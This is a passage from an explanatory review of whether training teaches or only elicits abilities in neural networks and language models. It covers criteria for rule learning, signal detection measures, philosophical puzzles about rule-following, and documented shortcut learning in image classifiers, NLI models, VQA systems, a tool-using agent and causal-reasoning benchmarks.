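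*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (May 2026) gives more direct evidence for new skills. It identifies 13 internal features whose scores for involvement in reasoning rose from near zero early in training to clearly positive by the end. The paper treats them as behaviours that training built from scratch, but a low early score may only mean that the model had the feature and did not yet use it for reasoning.

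Image generators allow a test that doesn't depend on mathematics benchmarks. Meral and colleagues, whose fixed vectors had reproduced most of the gains from reinforcement learning, also trained such vectors directly on the reward. With all other weights frozen, the vectors achieved 104.6% of the weight-trained models' gain in rendering text and 103.6% of their gain on a measure of human preference. When supervised training had taught a generator to draw a fictional person, vectors recovered only 68% to 83% of the gain in likeness, less than a LoRA update with the same number of parameters. One would expect this difference if reinforcement learning mostly elicits abilities while supervised training can add content. Meral and colleagues leave open whether current reinforcement learning doesn't need more complex changes or can't learn them.

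*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, a review from February 2026, concludes that reinforcement learning sharpens what a model already does well but may also produce new behaviour near the edge of its competence. The length of training could matter too. Wang and colleagues trained for 300 steps, and Zhang and colleagues used a model from step 460. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, a model that seemed to have stopped improving rose from 30.0% to 40.8% accuracy after 2,000 more steps, even under lenient scoring meant to separate reasoning from answer format.

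## When a fit counts as having learned a rule

Whether training taught a model an ability or only brought out one it already had depends on what counts as having learned a rule. This is easier to examine with a task small enough to check completely. The input is two different digits, and the answer is "yes" if the first is larger and "no" otherwise. There are 90 such ordered pairs, 45 for each answer. The training set contains 20 of them, of which 19 (95%) have the answer "yes" and one, (3, 8), has the answer "no". It never includes the same two digits in both orders.

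### Three learners and four tests

Three of the learners from the ink-colour example can attempt this task: the constant "yes", the stored table with "yes" as its default, and the rule. Their expected scores are:

| Learner | Training pairs | New pairs, 95% "yes" | New pairs, 50% "yes" | Training pairs with the digits swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 95% | 95% | 50% | 5% |
| Stored table | 100% | 95% | 50% | 5% |
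| Rule | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On new pairs from the same source, the rule scores only five points higher. If every test pair had the answer "yes", all three learners would score 100%. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes the same mistake in memory research, where people are tested only on items whose correct answer is "yes". Someone who studies 25 faces and then says "yes" to all 25 may remember every face or none, and only a test that includes unfamiliar faces can distinguish these cases.

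Swapping the digits reverses every answer, so the constant and the table get 19 of the 20 swapped pairs wrong. But the table does badly only because its default is "yes". With "no" as the default, it would get 19 right without comparing any digits. A safer test is to show both orders of two digits that never appeared together in training, and give credit only if both answers are right. Any fixed default would score zero, because it gives the same answer to both orders.

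### What five criteria catch

A fourth learner is useful here. It answers "yes" when the first digit is 5 or more and ignores the second digit. This is right for 70 of the 90 pairs, or 78%. The four learners compare as follows, with the figures for the first-digit learner taken over all 90 pairs:

| Criterion | Constant | Stored table | First digit only | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answer depends on the input | No | Barely | Yes | Yes |
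| New pairs right in both orders | 0% | 0% | 56% | 100% |
| New pairs right when half are "yes" | 50% | 50% | 78% | 100% |
| Shorter than a list of the answers | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, with enough varied answers |
| Computes the relation internally | No | No | No | Yes |

Requiring the output to depend on the input rules out the constant but little else. The stored table meets this requirement even though its answer differs from the constant's for only one pair in 90.

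The next criterion is whether the fit responds correctly when its inputs change. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests this in language models with paired questions. In one pair, the first question is whether it is wise to use a humidifier in a very dry room, and the second is whether it is wise in a dangerously wet one. A model that has learned what humidifiers do but doesn't take the state of the room into account will favour "yes" equally in both cases.

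Testing on a new distribution exposes learners that rely on a pattern that the new test breaks. Balancing the answers removes the advantage of saying "yes", but it would not expose the learner that used ink colour in the earlier example unless the test also broke the link between ink colour and answer.

Description length is the size of the shortest set of instructions that reproduces the answers. In many programming languages, the rule can be written as "a>b", which is three characters or 24 bits. The 20 training answers take 20 bits at one bit each, but only one of them is "no", and identifying it takes log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 bits. The shortest description of this training set is therefore "all yes, with one exception", not the rule. For all 90 pairs, the rule is much shorter than a list of the answers, which needs about 86 bits even when the reader knows that half of them are "yes". Because exceptions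 take few bits to store when nearly all the answers are the same, this criterion can favour a learner that memorised the exceptions over one that learned the rule.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measure description length without writing the model out as a program. Before training on each example, the model predicts its answer, and an answer with predicted probability p costs −log₂ p bits. Adding up these costs gives the length of a message from which someone with a copy of the untrained model could reconstruct all the answers and repeat the training. The researchers then subtract what the same number of new examples would cost under the finished model:

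excess description length = Σ −log₂ p(answer i, before training on it) − n × (average cost of a new answer after training)

The difference estimates how much the model learned that helps with new examples. It is about zero for random answers, however thoroughly the model memorises them. But a model that learns only that 95% of answers are "yes" cuts its average loss from 1 bit to 0.29 bits, so the difference is positive here too. Donoway and colleagues stress that the measure doesn't show how a model makes its predictions.

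A researcher has to look inside the network to apply the last criterion. A unit with weights of 1 and −1 computes the difference between the digits, and its answer depends on the sign of that difference. For (4, 6) the difference is −2. Adding 3 to it inside the unit should change the answer to "yes", just as replacing the 4 with a 7 would. A stored table has no such difference to change. Researchers have traced a working mechanism in this way in small networks that learned modular addition. The criterion shouldn't be limited to one mechanism, though, because a network could also compare digits by counting up from one of them.

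### What moving an output bias changes

The first-digit learner also shows why an output bias can raise accuracy without improving a network's ability to tell the two kinds of pair apart. Give it the score x₁ + b, where x₁ is the first digit and b is the bias, and let it answer "yes" when the score is above zero. A "yes" to a pair whose answer is "yes" is a hit, and a "yes" to any other pair is a false alarm. Over all 90 pairs, the results are:

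| b | Answers "yes" when the first digit is | Hits | False alarms | Accuracy if 50% are "yes" | Accuracy if 95% are "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4.5 | 5 or more | 78% | 22% | 78% | 78% |
| −2.5 | 3 or more | 93% | 47% | 73% | 91% |
| −0.5 | 1 or more | 100% | 80% | 60% | 96% |
| 0.5 | Anything | 100% | 100% | 50% | 95% |

Raising b from −4.5 to −0.5 lifts accuracy on the lopsided data by 18 points and lowers it on balanced data by the same amount. The learner misses fewer "yes" pairs and wrongly accepts more "no" pairs.

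Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study uncertain judgements, separates these two aspects of performance. It assumes that each item produces some amount of evidence and that the observer says "yes" when the evidence exceeds a threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average evidence for the two kinds of item, in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, collect the formulas for several versions of the theory. The simplest assumes bell curves of equal width:

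d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the hit rate, F is the false-alarm rate, and z converts a rate into standard deviations, with z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) ≈ 1. A negative c means that a person is inclined to say "yes". In the encyclopedia's example, one person recognises 84% of studied faces and wrongly accepts 16% of new ones, while another recognises 98% and wrongly accepts 50%. On a balanced test, they score 84% and 74%, yet both have a d′ of about 2. Their values of c are 0 and −1. If 95% of the test faces were studied ones, the second person would score about 96% and appear to have the better memory.

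For the first-digit learner, moving b from −4.5 to −2.5 changes c from 0 to −0.71, while d′ goes only from 1.53 to 1.58. Even that small rise reflects no real gain, because the digits do not follow bell curves. The area under the ROC curve avoids this assumption. The curve plots hits against false alarms for every possible threshold, and the area under it is the probability that a random "yes" pair has a higher score than a random "no" pair, counting ties as half. An output bias adds the same amount to both scores:

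s₁ + b > s₂ + b exactly when s₁ > s₂

So the area cannot change. It is 0.87 for the first-digit learner at every value of b, 0.5 for the constant, 0.51 for the stored table and 1 for the rule.

This proof covers only a bias on the output. A bias on a hidden unit can change the area. Suppose a hidden ReLU unit computes max(0, x₁ − x₂ + h) and the network uses that unit's output as the score. With h = −10, the score is zero for every pair and the area is 0.5. With h = 0, "yes" pairs have positive scores, "no" pairs score zero, and the area is 1.

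Steering vectors act as hidden-layer biases, so only experiments can show whether they change a model's readiness to act or its sensitivity, meaning how well it can tell when to act. Dong and colleagues found that adding a fixed direction to a model's internal activations made it more or less ready to approve an action but did not significantly change its sensitivity. Training models to imitate their own steered copies had the same effect. Accuracy rose for models that had been too reluctant to act and fell for those that had been too ready. Training on the correct answers raised sensitivity as well.

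Prompts also seem to act mostly on the criterion. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) reaches this conclusion by counting refusals of unsafe requests as hits and refusals of safe ones as false alarms. In *Represented but misread* (2026), attempts to shift models' response bias changed d′ by 0.14 on average, in no consistent direction. Changes that small are hard to interpret because the formula for d′ assumes equal spread, and when the spread is unequal, moving the criterion can change the calculated d′ by itself. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) found unequal spread in every model it tested.

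### Many rules fit the same examples

The training set contains 20 pairs and omits the other 70. Each omitted pair could be "yes" or "no", so 2⁷⁰ functions, or about 10²¹, fit the training set. For any unseen pair, half of these functions give "yes" and half give "no", so a learner that treated them all as equally likely could do no better than chance on new pairs. Any learner that generalises must favour some functions over others, whether because of its architecture, its starting weights or its training method.

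Testing all 90 pairs would show whether the answers are right for digits, but not whether they would be right for larger numbers. A program that compares numbers as text, character by character, gets every pair of digits right but ranks 9 above 10 because "9" comes after "1".

The philosopher Nelson Goodman made the general point with an invented colour. An object is "grue" if it is green and someone observes it before a certain date, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald observed before that date is both green and grue, but an emerald first observed later must be blue to be grue. The definition of "grue" mentions a date only because we start with "green" and "blue". People who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would need a date to define "green". Description length has the same weakness, because "a>b" is short only in a programming language that already has a symbol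 for "greater than".

Saul Kripke's version concerns what a person means by a word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) describes his example of someone who has never added numbers as large as 57. Kripke's sceptic suggests that by "plus" this person has always meant "quus", which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. All the person's past answers fit both meanings. How the person would answer in future doesn't settle which one they meant, because people can respond only to numbers of limited size, and another version of quus could differ from plus beyond that limit. An instruction in the person's head doesn't settle it either, since its words could have deviant meanings too.

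*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) applies this argument to language models. A training set is a finite history of use, and so is a benchmark, even one made of unusual cases. Passing a benchmark can therefore rule out many alternatives but never all of them.

David Lewis answered Kripke by arguing that some functions are more natural than others. Adding treats every case alike, while "quadding is worse by a disjunction", since it needs a separate clause for large numbers. James Shaw similarly holds that we mean addition because it is the most regular and uniform continuation of our clear uses. Critics reply that it is unclear what makes a mathematical function natural, and that people know what they mean without working out which hypothesis is simplest. The second reply matters less for a network, because there we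 are asking which function it will compute, not how it knows what it means.

The claim that a learner "has learned the rule" is incomplete until someone states the range of cases and which continuation counts as going on in the same way. Ninety tests can settle whether a network compares any two digits correctly, but saying that it "compares numbers" is a prediction about untested cases, which rests on a preference for uniform functions. Some philosophers ask for more. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) argues, following Wittgenstein, that a machine can match the pattern of addition without following the rule, because following a rule means taking part in a practice where others can correct and justify what one does. No test of a network's answers could show that it follows a rule in that sense.

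Even with a fixed range, failures can be hard to interpret. Barman and colleagues gave models an explicit step-by-step rule for addition and asked them to write out every step. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 90% on five-digit numbers to 39% on 35-digit numbers. Independent slips at a constant rate per digit would reduce 90% to 0.9⁷, or 48%, so much of this decline could come from a model that has the rule but applies it imperfectly. Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy fell from 82% to zero. Constant slips would have left about 25%, so something else must have gone wrong. Correct answers can also mislead, since only 24 of Qwen's 90 correct five-digit sums came with a correct sequence of steps. It may have used another method that works for the other 66, but those answers were not evidence that it had followed the rule it was given.

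### Whether correct behaviour is enough

Someone might object that the internal mechanism is irrelevant, because a system that gives the right answer in every relevant case has nothing left to learn. For example, no test on digits can distinguish a table of all 90 answers from the rule.

The best-known reply is the philosopher Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), which argues against the idea that a machine is intelligent if it can hold a sensible conversation. People can type only finitely many different conversations in an hour, so Block imagines programmers listing every one in which one side always responds sensibly. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. It does the same after each later sentence, matching the whole conversation so far. The machine would respond sensibly to anything, yet Block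 thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster", since the programmers thought of every reply. He compares it to someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other.

One objection is that Block's machine would be too large to build. He considers an estimate of 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings of 100 sentences, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition of intelligence. Opponents who add that an intelligent system must avoid this combinatorial explosion are accepting that internal processing matters.

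*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues instead that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processing, shows that it lacks intelligence. The blog post *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) defends behavioural tests by arguing that no memorising machine could actually pass the Turing test.

The argument from size is strong for real networks. A table for comparing numbers of up to 20 digits needs about 10⁴⁰ entries, far more than any computer can store, so a network that correctly compares random new pairs of such numbers must be doing something other than looking them up. Behaviour can therefore be very good evidence of a rule, provided the range is much larger than the network's capacity to store answers. But this is an inference about what happens inside the network, so it supports Block's view that the inside matters. The inference fails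 on a range as small as 90 pairs, where the full table and the rule give the same answers. They differ only when the range grows to include pairs such as 12 and 7, which the table has no entry for but a unit that subtracts one number from the other can still compare.

### Switching on an existing rule

Another objection is that changing a bias can produce a network that follows a rule, so it seems wrong to call the change shallow. For example, an output unit with the score x₁ − x₂ + 10, where x₁ and x₂ are digits, always answers "yes", because two digits differ by at most 9 and the score is always positive. If training lowers the bias from 10 to 0, the unit compares every pair correctly and meets all five criteria.

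The objection is correct that the finished unit has the rule. But this training did not teach it to compare, because its weights were already 1 and −1 beforehand. A second unit with both weights at zero and a bias of 10 would behave identically before training, but no change to its bias could raise its accuracy above 50% on balanced pairs. Behaviour after training therefore shows what a system can do, but not what that training contributed.

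The scores of these two units show the difference even before training, since the area under the ROC curve is 1 for the first and 0.5 for the second. This check can fail with a hidden bias. The ReLU unit with h = −10 has an area of 0.5, which is chance level, although its weights already contain the comparison. To detect the comparison, a researcher would have to examine the weights or give the same training to a network whose weights don't contain it.

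Another approach is to measure how much information the training had to supply. If a learner only has to choose between "always yes" and "compare the digits", the 19 "yes" pairs fit both rules, and the single pair (3, 8) is enough to distinguish them. Donoway and colleagues note that one example can resolve many bits of uncertainty. If only one of eight candidate rules gives "no" for (3, 8), that answer rules out the other seven, a gain of three bits. A learner that starts with all 2⁹⁰ functions equally likely would instead need all 90 answers. By this measure, the 26-byte update that improved a model's mathematics supplied very little of the ability it brought out.

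Donoway and colleagues report supporting evidence from companion experiments, where first teaching a model a skill such as multiplication in a different notation cut the information it later needed for the target task by a factor of about 10 to 100. Small adapters began to fall behind full fine-tuning at roughly 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trained parameter when the model already had the ability, and above 1 bit when the ability was new.

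Based on these figures, selecting and learning seem to differ more in degree than in kind. The masks that turned random networks into digit classifiers also only selected among existing units, but the random weights contained no trained rule, so much of the learning happened through the selection. Donoway and colleagues analyze only supervised fine-tuning and leave the extension to reinforcement learning for later work.

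## Shortcuts found in image, language and agent models

Most tasks have far more than 90 possible inputs, so nobody can check a model on all of them. Researchers usually suspect a particular cue and look for signs that the model relies on it. One sign is a fall in accuracy on a test where the cue no longer goes with the answer. Such a fall is easy to measure, but it can also happen because the new test is harder or because its answers follow a different standard.

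A closer check is to change only the cue and compare the model's answers before and after. If the answer changes and the edit altered nothing else, the model relies on the cue. Researchers can also look for an internal trace of the cue, such as a part of an image that strongly drives the network's output. A trace shows that the network detects the cue, but not that it uses the cue for the task.

*The Clever Hans Mirage* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the famous case of Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic at exhibitions in Germany in the early twentieth century. Hans relied on his trainer's involuntary body language. Asking him the same sum with the trainer out of sight would remove that cue without changing the arithmetic.

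### Chest X-rays and hospitals

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Pneumonia was more common in the Mount Sinai images (34.2%) than in the NIH ones (1.2%). The network's area under the ROC curve was 0.931 on new images from both hospitals, but 0.815 on images from a third hospital system, in Indiana.

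A model could get much of the first score by knowing only which hospital each image came from. About 91.5% of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai, compared with 20.1% of the others. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, with no information about the lungs, gives an area under the ROC curve of about (1 + 0.915 − 0.201)/2 ≈ 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for this ranking on their test images.

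In Indiana, the network scored higher than networks trained on either hospital alone (0.725 and 0.756), though Indiana had only 39 pneumonia images, so these differences are uncertain. Its score of 0.931 was misleading because knowing which hospital an image came from could raise it. On each training hospital separately, where that knowledge could not help, the network scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. Networks trained on only one of the hospitals did about as well on that hospital's images (0.802 and 0.750).

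In a further experiment, the researchers varied how strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia. They put together five data sets, each with 10,000 patients per hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%:

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | Area on new images from both | Area in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
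| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The network's score on the two hospitals it was trained on rose as the gap between their pneumonia rates widened, while its score in Indiana tended to fall. This is better evidence of a shortcut than the original drop in Indiana, because the researchers deliberately changed the link between hospital and disease.

Zech and colleagues also trained a separate network to recognise the hospital, and it was right for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. Heatmaps showed that it responded strongly to a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. Covering the token would not have hidden the hospital, however, because on average 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify it. These results show that the hospital was easy to detect, but they come from a different network from the one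 that diagnosed pneumonia.

*Machine learning applied on chest x-ray can aid in the diagnosis*, a paper on COVID-19, warns that most published studies took their images of people without COVID-19 from a collection of x-rays of children aged one to five. A network trained on these images could tell the two groups apart by age.

### Birds and backgrounds

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a data set called Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto pictures of water or land, which let them control the background. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds were on water and 95% of landbirds were on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. In the test set, each kind of bird appeared equally often on both backgrounds.

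The researchers fine-tuned a standard image network until it classified every training image correctly. Its average accuracy on new images was 97.3%, weighted to match the training set's mix of birds and backgrounds. Its accuracy on the combination of bird and background it handled worst (worst-group accuracy) was only 60.0%.

A network that used only the background would average 95% accuracy and get every bird on the unusual background wrong. The trained network did better, so it must have used the bird as well. But after one pass through the training images, a network with the same settings averaged 93.8% and scored 6.7% on its worst group, close to the result of using only the background. Further training raised accuracy on the training images to 100% in every group, but the network still got two in five new images in the worst group wrong, so it had probably memorised some of the training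 birds on the unusual background.

Sagawa and colleagues found a similar gap in CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. A network trained to recognise blond hair averaged 94.8% accuracy, but scored 41.1% on the worst combination of hair colour and gender. Blond men made up only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images. This result is less clear-cut than the Waterbirds result, where the researchers chose the background, because portraits of blond men may differ from the rest in other ways too.

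### Sentence pairs and shared words

In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models answered "yes" whenever the second sentence reused words from the first. If the first sentence is "The lawyer was helped by the judge", this shortcut gives the right answer for "The judge helped the lawyer" but the wrong answer for "The lawyer helped the judge".

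The usual training set, MNLI, does little to discourage this shortcut. It contains 392,702 sentence pairs, of which 2,158 support the shortcut and 261 contradict it. In 133 of those 261, only the first sentence contains a negation, so a model could label those pairs correctly by using negation as another cue.

McCoy and colleagues built a test called HANS, with 30,000 sentence pairs in which the first sentence contains every word of the second. The first sentence implies the second in half of the pairs. Some pairs test narrower versions of the shortcut. In one version, the second sentence is an unbroken run of words from the first. For example, "The doctor near the actor danced" contains "the actor danced" but does not imply it. In another, the second sentence is a complete clause from the first. For example, "If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not imply that the artist slept.

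BERT scored 84% on MNLI. On HANS, it was almost always right when the answer was "yes", but scored far below the 50% expected by chance when the answer was "no". It failed on every pair in which the subject and object had swapped places. Three language experts averaged 97% on a sample of HANS, and 95 people recruited online averaged 76%.

The pattern of BERT's errors is more informative than its low score. People recruited online also found HANS hard, but they were about equally accurate when the correct answer was "yes" (75%) and when it was "no" (77%). BERT's errors were nearly all on pairs where the correct answer was "no". HANS alone could not distinguish reliance on shared words from a habit of always answering "yes", because every pair in it shares words, but BERT's score on MNLI rules out that habit.

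BERT probably made these errors despite being able to tell subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues note that the same model had done well at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires that distinction. A model can have information and not use it for a particular task, so finding a cue in a model's internal representations is, on its own, weak evidence that the model relies on it.

When the researchers added 30,000 examples resembling HANS to the training data, BERT did very well on HANS and no worse on MNLI. But BERT could also learn a new shortcut from the added examples. In one experiment, the added passive sentences all had the answer "no", and BERT failed on every passive sentence whose answer was "yes".

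### A constant for each type of question

Visual question answering systems receive a picture and a question about it. If "tennis" is the most common answer to questions beginning "what sport", a system can do fairly well on those questions by always answering "tennis". This resembles the optimal constant solution, but with a separate constant for each type of question. The system has to read the first few words of the question but can ignore the picture.

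In *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (2017), a baseline that always gives the most common training answer for the question type scores 35% on one version of a standard data set and 32% on the next. The paper then re-divides the data so that the most common answers in training and testing no longer match. In one version of the new split, the most common answer to "what sport" is "tennis" in training and "skiing" in the test. A system that has learned only the most common training answers will do badly on this test, while one that uses the picture should lose much less accuracy.

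*Overcoming Language Priors in Visual Question Answering via Distinguishing Superficially Similar Instances* (2022) gives an example of such an error. Asked about the colour of the last man's trousers, a system called UpDn answered "white", the most common training answer to questions beginning "what color is the". But UpDn had also focused on another man, who was wearing a white shirt. A bias towards "white" might have led it to the shirt, or it might simply have looked at the wrong man. Researchers need to compare answers across many questions to tell these explanations apart.

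### Finding text shortcuts automatically

In all these cases, researchers had to guess the cue before they could test for it. *UNMASK*, from August 2026, automates the guessing. A language model reads training texts without their answers and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short program that returns true or false for any text. Statistical tests then keep only patterns that predict an answer in two separate parts of the data. On MNLI, this reduced 625 proposals to ten.

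The next step tests the classifier itself. A language model rewrites examples to remove the pattern while keeping the correct answer the same. If the classifier relies on the pattern, its probability for the associated answer should fall. Some of the average falls were:

| Pattern | Associated answer | Fall in probability |
|---|---|---|
| The sentences share more than two words | First implies second | 15.0 points |
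| The second sentence is over 1.5 times as long | Neither implied nor contradicted | 11.1 points |
| The second sentence contains a negation | First contradicts second | 7.9 points |
| "Always" or "every" in the first sentence, "never" or "no" in the second | First contradicts second | 7.4 points |

The tests confirmed nine of the ten patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa, a later model with a similar design. RoBERTa also scored about 74% on HANS after ordinary training, compared with about 52% for BERT.

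The last pattern in the table failed for both models, even though it had the strongest statistical link to its answer. *UNMASK* presents this as an example of a correlation that models ignore, but the example is weak. The pattern's average fall was larger than those of two patterns that passed, and it occurs in only 1% of contradictions, so the test may have had too few examples to confirm it.

In film reviews, words such as "superb" and "stupid" strongly predicted whether a review was positive or negative. But removing them while preserving the overall opinion changed the classifier's probabilities by less than one point on average, and none of the 13 patterns passed the test.

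In a data set of online comments, removing racial or ethnic terms lowered BERT's probability that a comment was toxic by 48.5 points, and removing insults such as "idiot" lowered it by 66.8 points. Relying on racial or ethnic terms is clearly a shortcut, but relying on insults may not be, because insults are part of what makes a comment toxic.

In a check of 100 accepted edits, six had not kept the correct answer. The method also removed several patterns at once when they occurred together, so the measured falls may overstate the effect of any single pattern.

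### An agent that searches on cue

An agent is a language model that can use tools, such as web search or Python. It can take a shortcut in choosing a tool and still reach the right answer. In *Spurious Tool Use* (September 2026), Yang, Zhang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters on 500 factual questions, where web search was useful, and 500 mathematics problems, where Python was useful. They rewarded the agent only for correct final answers.

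In each training run, the researchers added one irrelevant cue to every factual question. They then gave the agent new mathematics problems, each with and without the cue. The agent searched the web at these rates:

| Cue | School problems, with cue | School problems, without | Harder problems, with cue | Harder problems, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A line naming a web index as the source | 40.1% | 0.9% | 22.6% | 2.7% |
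| A "reference" tag | 21.3% | 1.2% | 9.5% | 1.8% |
| An instruction to put the answer inside tags | 9.5% | 0.0% | 23.4% | 1.7% |

Before training, the agent almost never searched on these problems, with or without the cues. Since the problems were otherwise identical, the extra searches are direct evidence that the cues influenced the trained agent. This influence would have been easy to miss in an accuracy test, because the agent solved 83.0% of the school problems with the web-index line and 84.4% without it.

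When the researchers instead added Python-related cues to the mathematics problems, the agent did not learn to use Python unnecessarily on factual questions. It had barely improved at mathematics during training, while its accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%. Yang and colleagues suggest that an agent associates a cue with a tool only once it has learned to use the tool well.

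The effect also depended on the cue's meaning. Attaching the Python cues to the factual questions increased unnecessary searches by at most 3.5 points. The model presumably already associated web indexes with searching, and training strengthened that association.

An imperfect correlation could also produce the shortcut. On the harder problems, the tag instruction increased searches by 21.7 points when it had appeared only with factual questions in training. The increase was 11.7 points when 80% of the questions it appeared with were factual, and zero when 70% were. The researchers trained only one agent per condition, so the exact threshold is uncertain.

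### Generated questions about cause and effect

CLADDER, a program released in 2023, generates yes-or-no questions about causes. A typical question describes which factors influence which, gives some probabilities, and asks whether one event makes another more likely. Because the program can keep generating new questions, a model cannot pass just by memorising old ones. But Clarke, Karn and colleagues found in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (October 2026) that a model can learn patterns in how the program writes questions.

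Comparing the first two probabilities is enough to answer many questions about average effects. The numbers don't affect the answer to questions about collider bias, a misleading correlation that can arise from selecting cases by a shared effect. That answer depends only on whether the question asks if one thing affects another or asks if it doesn't.

Clarke and colleagues trained a random forest, a simple classifier that combines many decision trees, on features such as the question's length, a few of its probabilities and certain phrases. It answered 87% of all questions correctly, including every collider question. They also fine-tuned four language models on up to 16,000 examples, which raised the models' accuracy from between 52% and 64% to more than 94%. Models with 3 billion and 32 billion parameters improved at about the same rate, and the researchers consider this a sign that the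 models were learning superficial features.

On CounterBench, a separate set of causal questions, the four models scored about 50% before fine-tuning and between 59% and 72% after training on 4,000 CLADDER examples, so some of what they learned transferred. But the random forest, also trained only on CLADDER, scored 79%, which shows that this transfer need not involve causal reasoning. High scores after fine-tuning on CLADDER are therefore poor evidence that a model can reason about causes.

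Clarke and colleagues suspect that leading commercial models also use these patterns, because their training data may include published CLADDER questions. When the researchers removed the background conditions, the description of the causal links or both, five leading models lost at most 4.2 points. With some or all of the probabilities missing, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. Deleting only "hard" from "hard-working" in one question changed GPT-5.2's answers from always right to almost always wrong.

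This evidence is less conclusive. Comparing the two probabilities is the correct causal calculation if no other factor influences both the cause and the outcome. A model that understood causation might assume this when the description was missing, and often be right.

Some of the paper's other results also fit poorly with the idea that the models learned CLADDER's patterns. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 76% to 92% when it could reason before answering, which suggests it was calculating something. On the collider questions, where the wording alone gives the answer, it scored only 59% even with reasoning. However, the commercial models all scored close to 50% on CounterBench, with or without reasoning, which would be surprising if they were generally good at this kind of causal question.

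### Success where shortcuts are unlikely to work

A model that takes a shortcut on one task may still have learned rules. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, October 2026) tested agents on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. A world expert could solve a typical one in about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered 98% of the problems correctly with web access and 92% without it. The answers were mostly numbers or sequences of numbers chosen to be hard to guess, so a favourite answer or a surface cue would have helped little.

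Memory probably helped, since many of the problems adapt published calculations. Chandra and colleagues infer that leading models have memorised much of the literature, because web access made little difference. But changing a calculation changes its answer, so the model still had to work out the new one. Leading models now also solve open mathematical problems with proofs that a computer can check step by step, where a method that only happens to give the right result is even less likely to succeed.

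Strong results like these do not rule out shortcuts elsewhere, and a model can use both a shortcut and a sound method on the same problem. When the web-index cue was present, the agent trained with it solved more than four in five school problems but ran unnecessary searches on many of them.

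## Why training favours the shortcut

Every Waterbirds photograph shows the bird, and the bird alone determines the right answer, yet networks trained on those photographs relied on the background. Gradient descent makes the largest changes to the parameters that lower the loss fastest. How fast a feature lowers the loss depends on how often it matches the right answer and how easily the network can extract it from the input.

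### Predictivity and availability

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2024), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, call these two properties predictivity and availability. They generated artificial data in which they could vary each one separately. Every example starts from two numbers, a shortcut feature s and a core feature c, which is the one the network should mainly use. The sign of each number indicates the answer with a chosen reliability. The network never sees s and c directly. It receives 100 inputs,

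x = a₁s·w₁ + a₂c·w₂

where w₁ and w₂ are random directions. Raising the amplification a₁ makes the shortcut more available without changing how well it predicts.

Neither feature predicted the label perfectly, so even the best possible classifier would use the shortcut somewhat. Hermann and colleagues therefore measured how much more a network relied on the shortcut than that classifier did. When both features were right 90% of the time, networks over-relied on the more amplified one. With enough amplification, they favoured a shortcut that was less predictive than the core feature. Deeper networks had a larger bias. Linear networks had little bias, but a single hidden layer of ReLU units was enough to produce it.

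To explain the difference, the researchers analysed the neural tangent kernels of both kinds of network. In a very wide two-layer linear network, they proved, the predictions are equally sensitive to both features, whatever their amplification. In a ReLU network, the more amplified shortcut has the greater influence whenever

a₁μ₁ > a₂μ₂

Here μ is the distance from the decision boundary to a feature's average value for one answer, and this distance grows with predictivity. A shortcut that is right 85% of the time would need only about 1.24 times as much amplification as a core feature that is right 90% of the time. The proof relies on an approximate kernel, and the two sensitivities first differ in their ninth derivatives, so the proof is better evidence for the direction of the bias than for its size.

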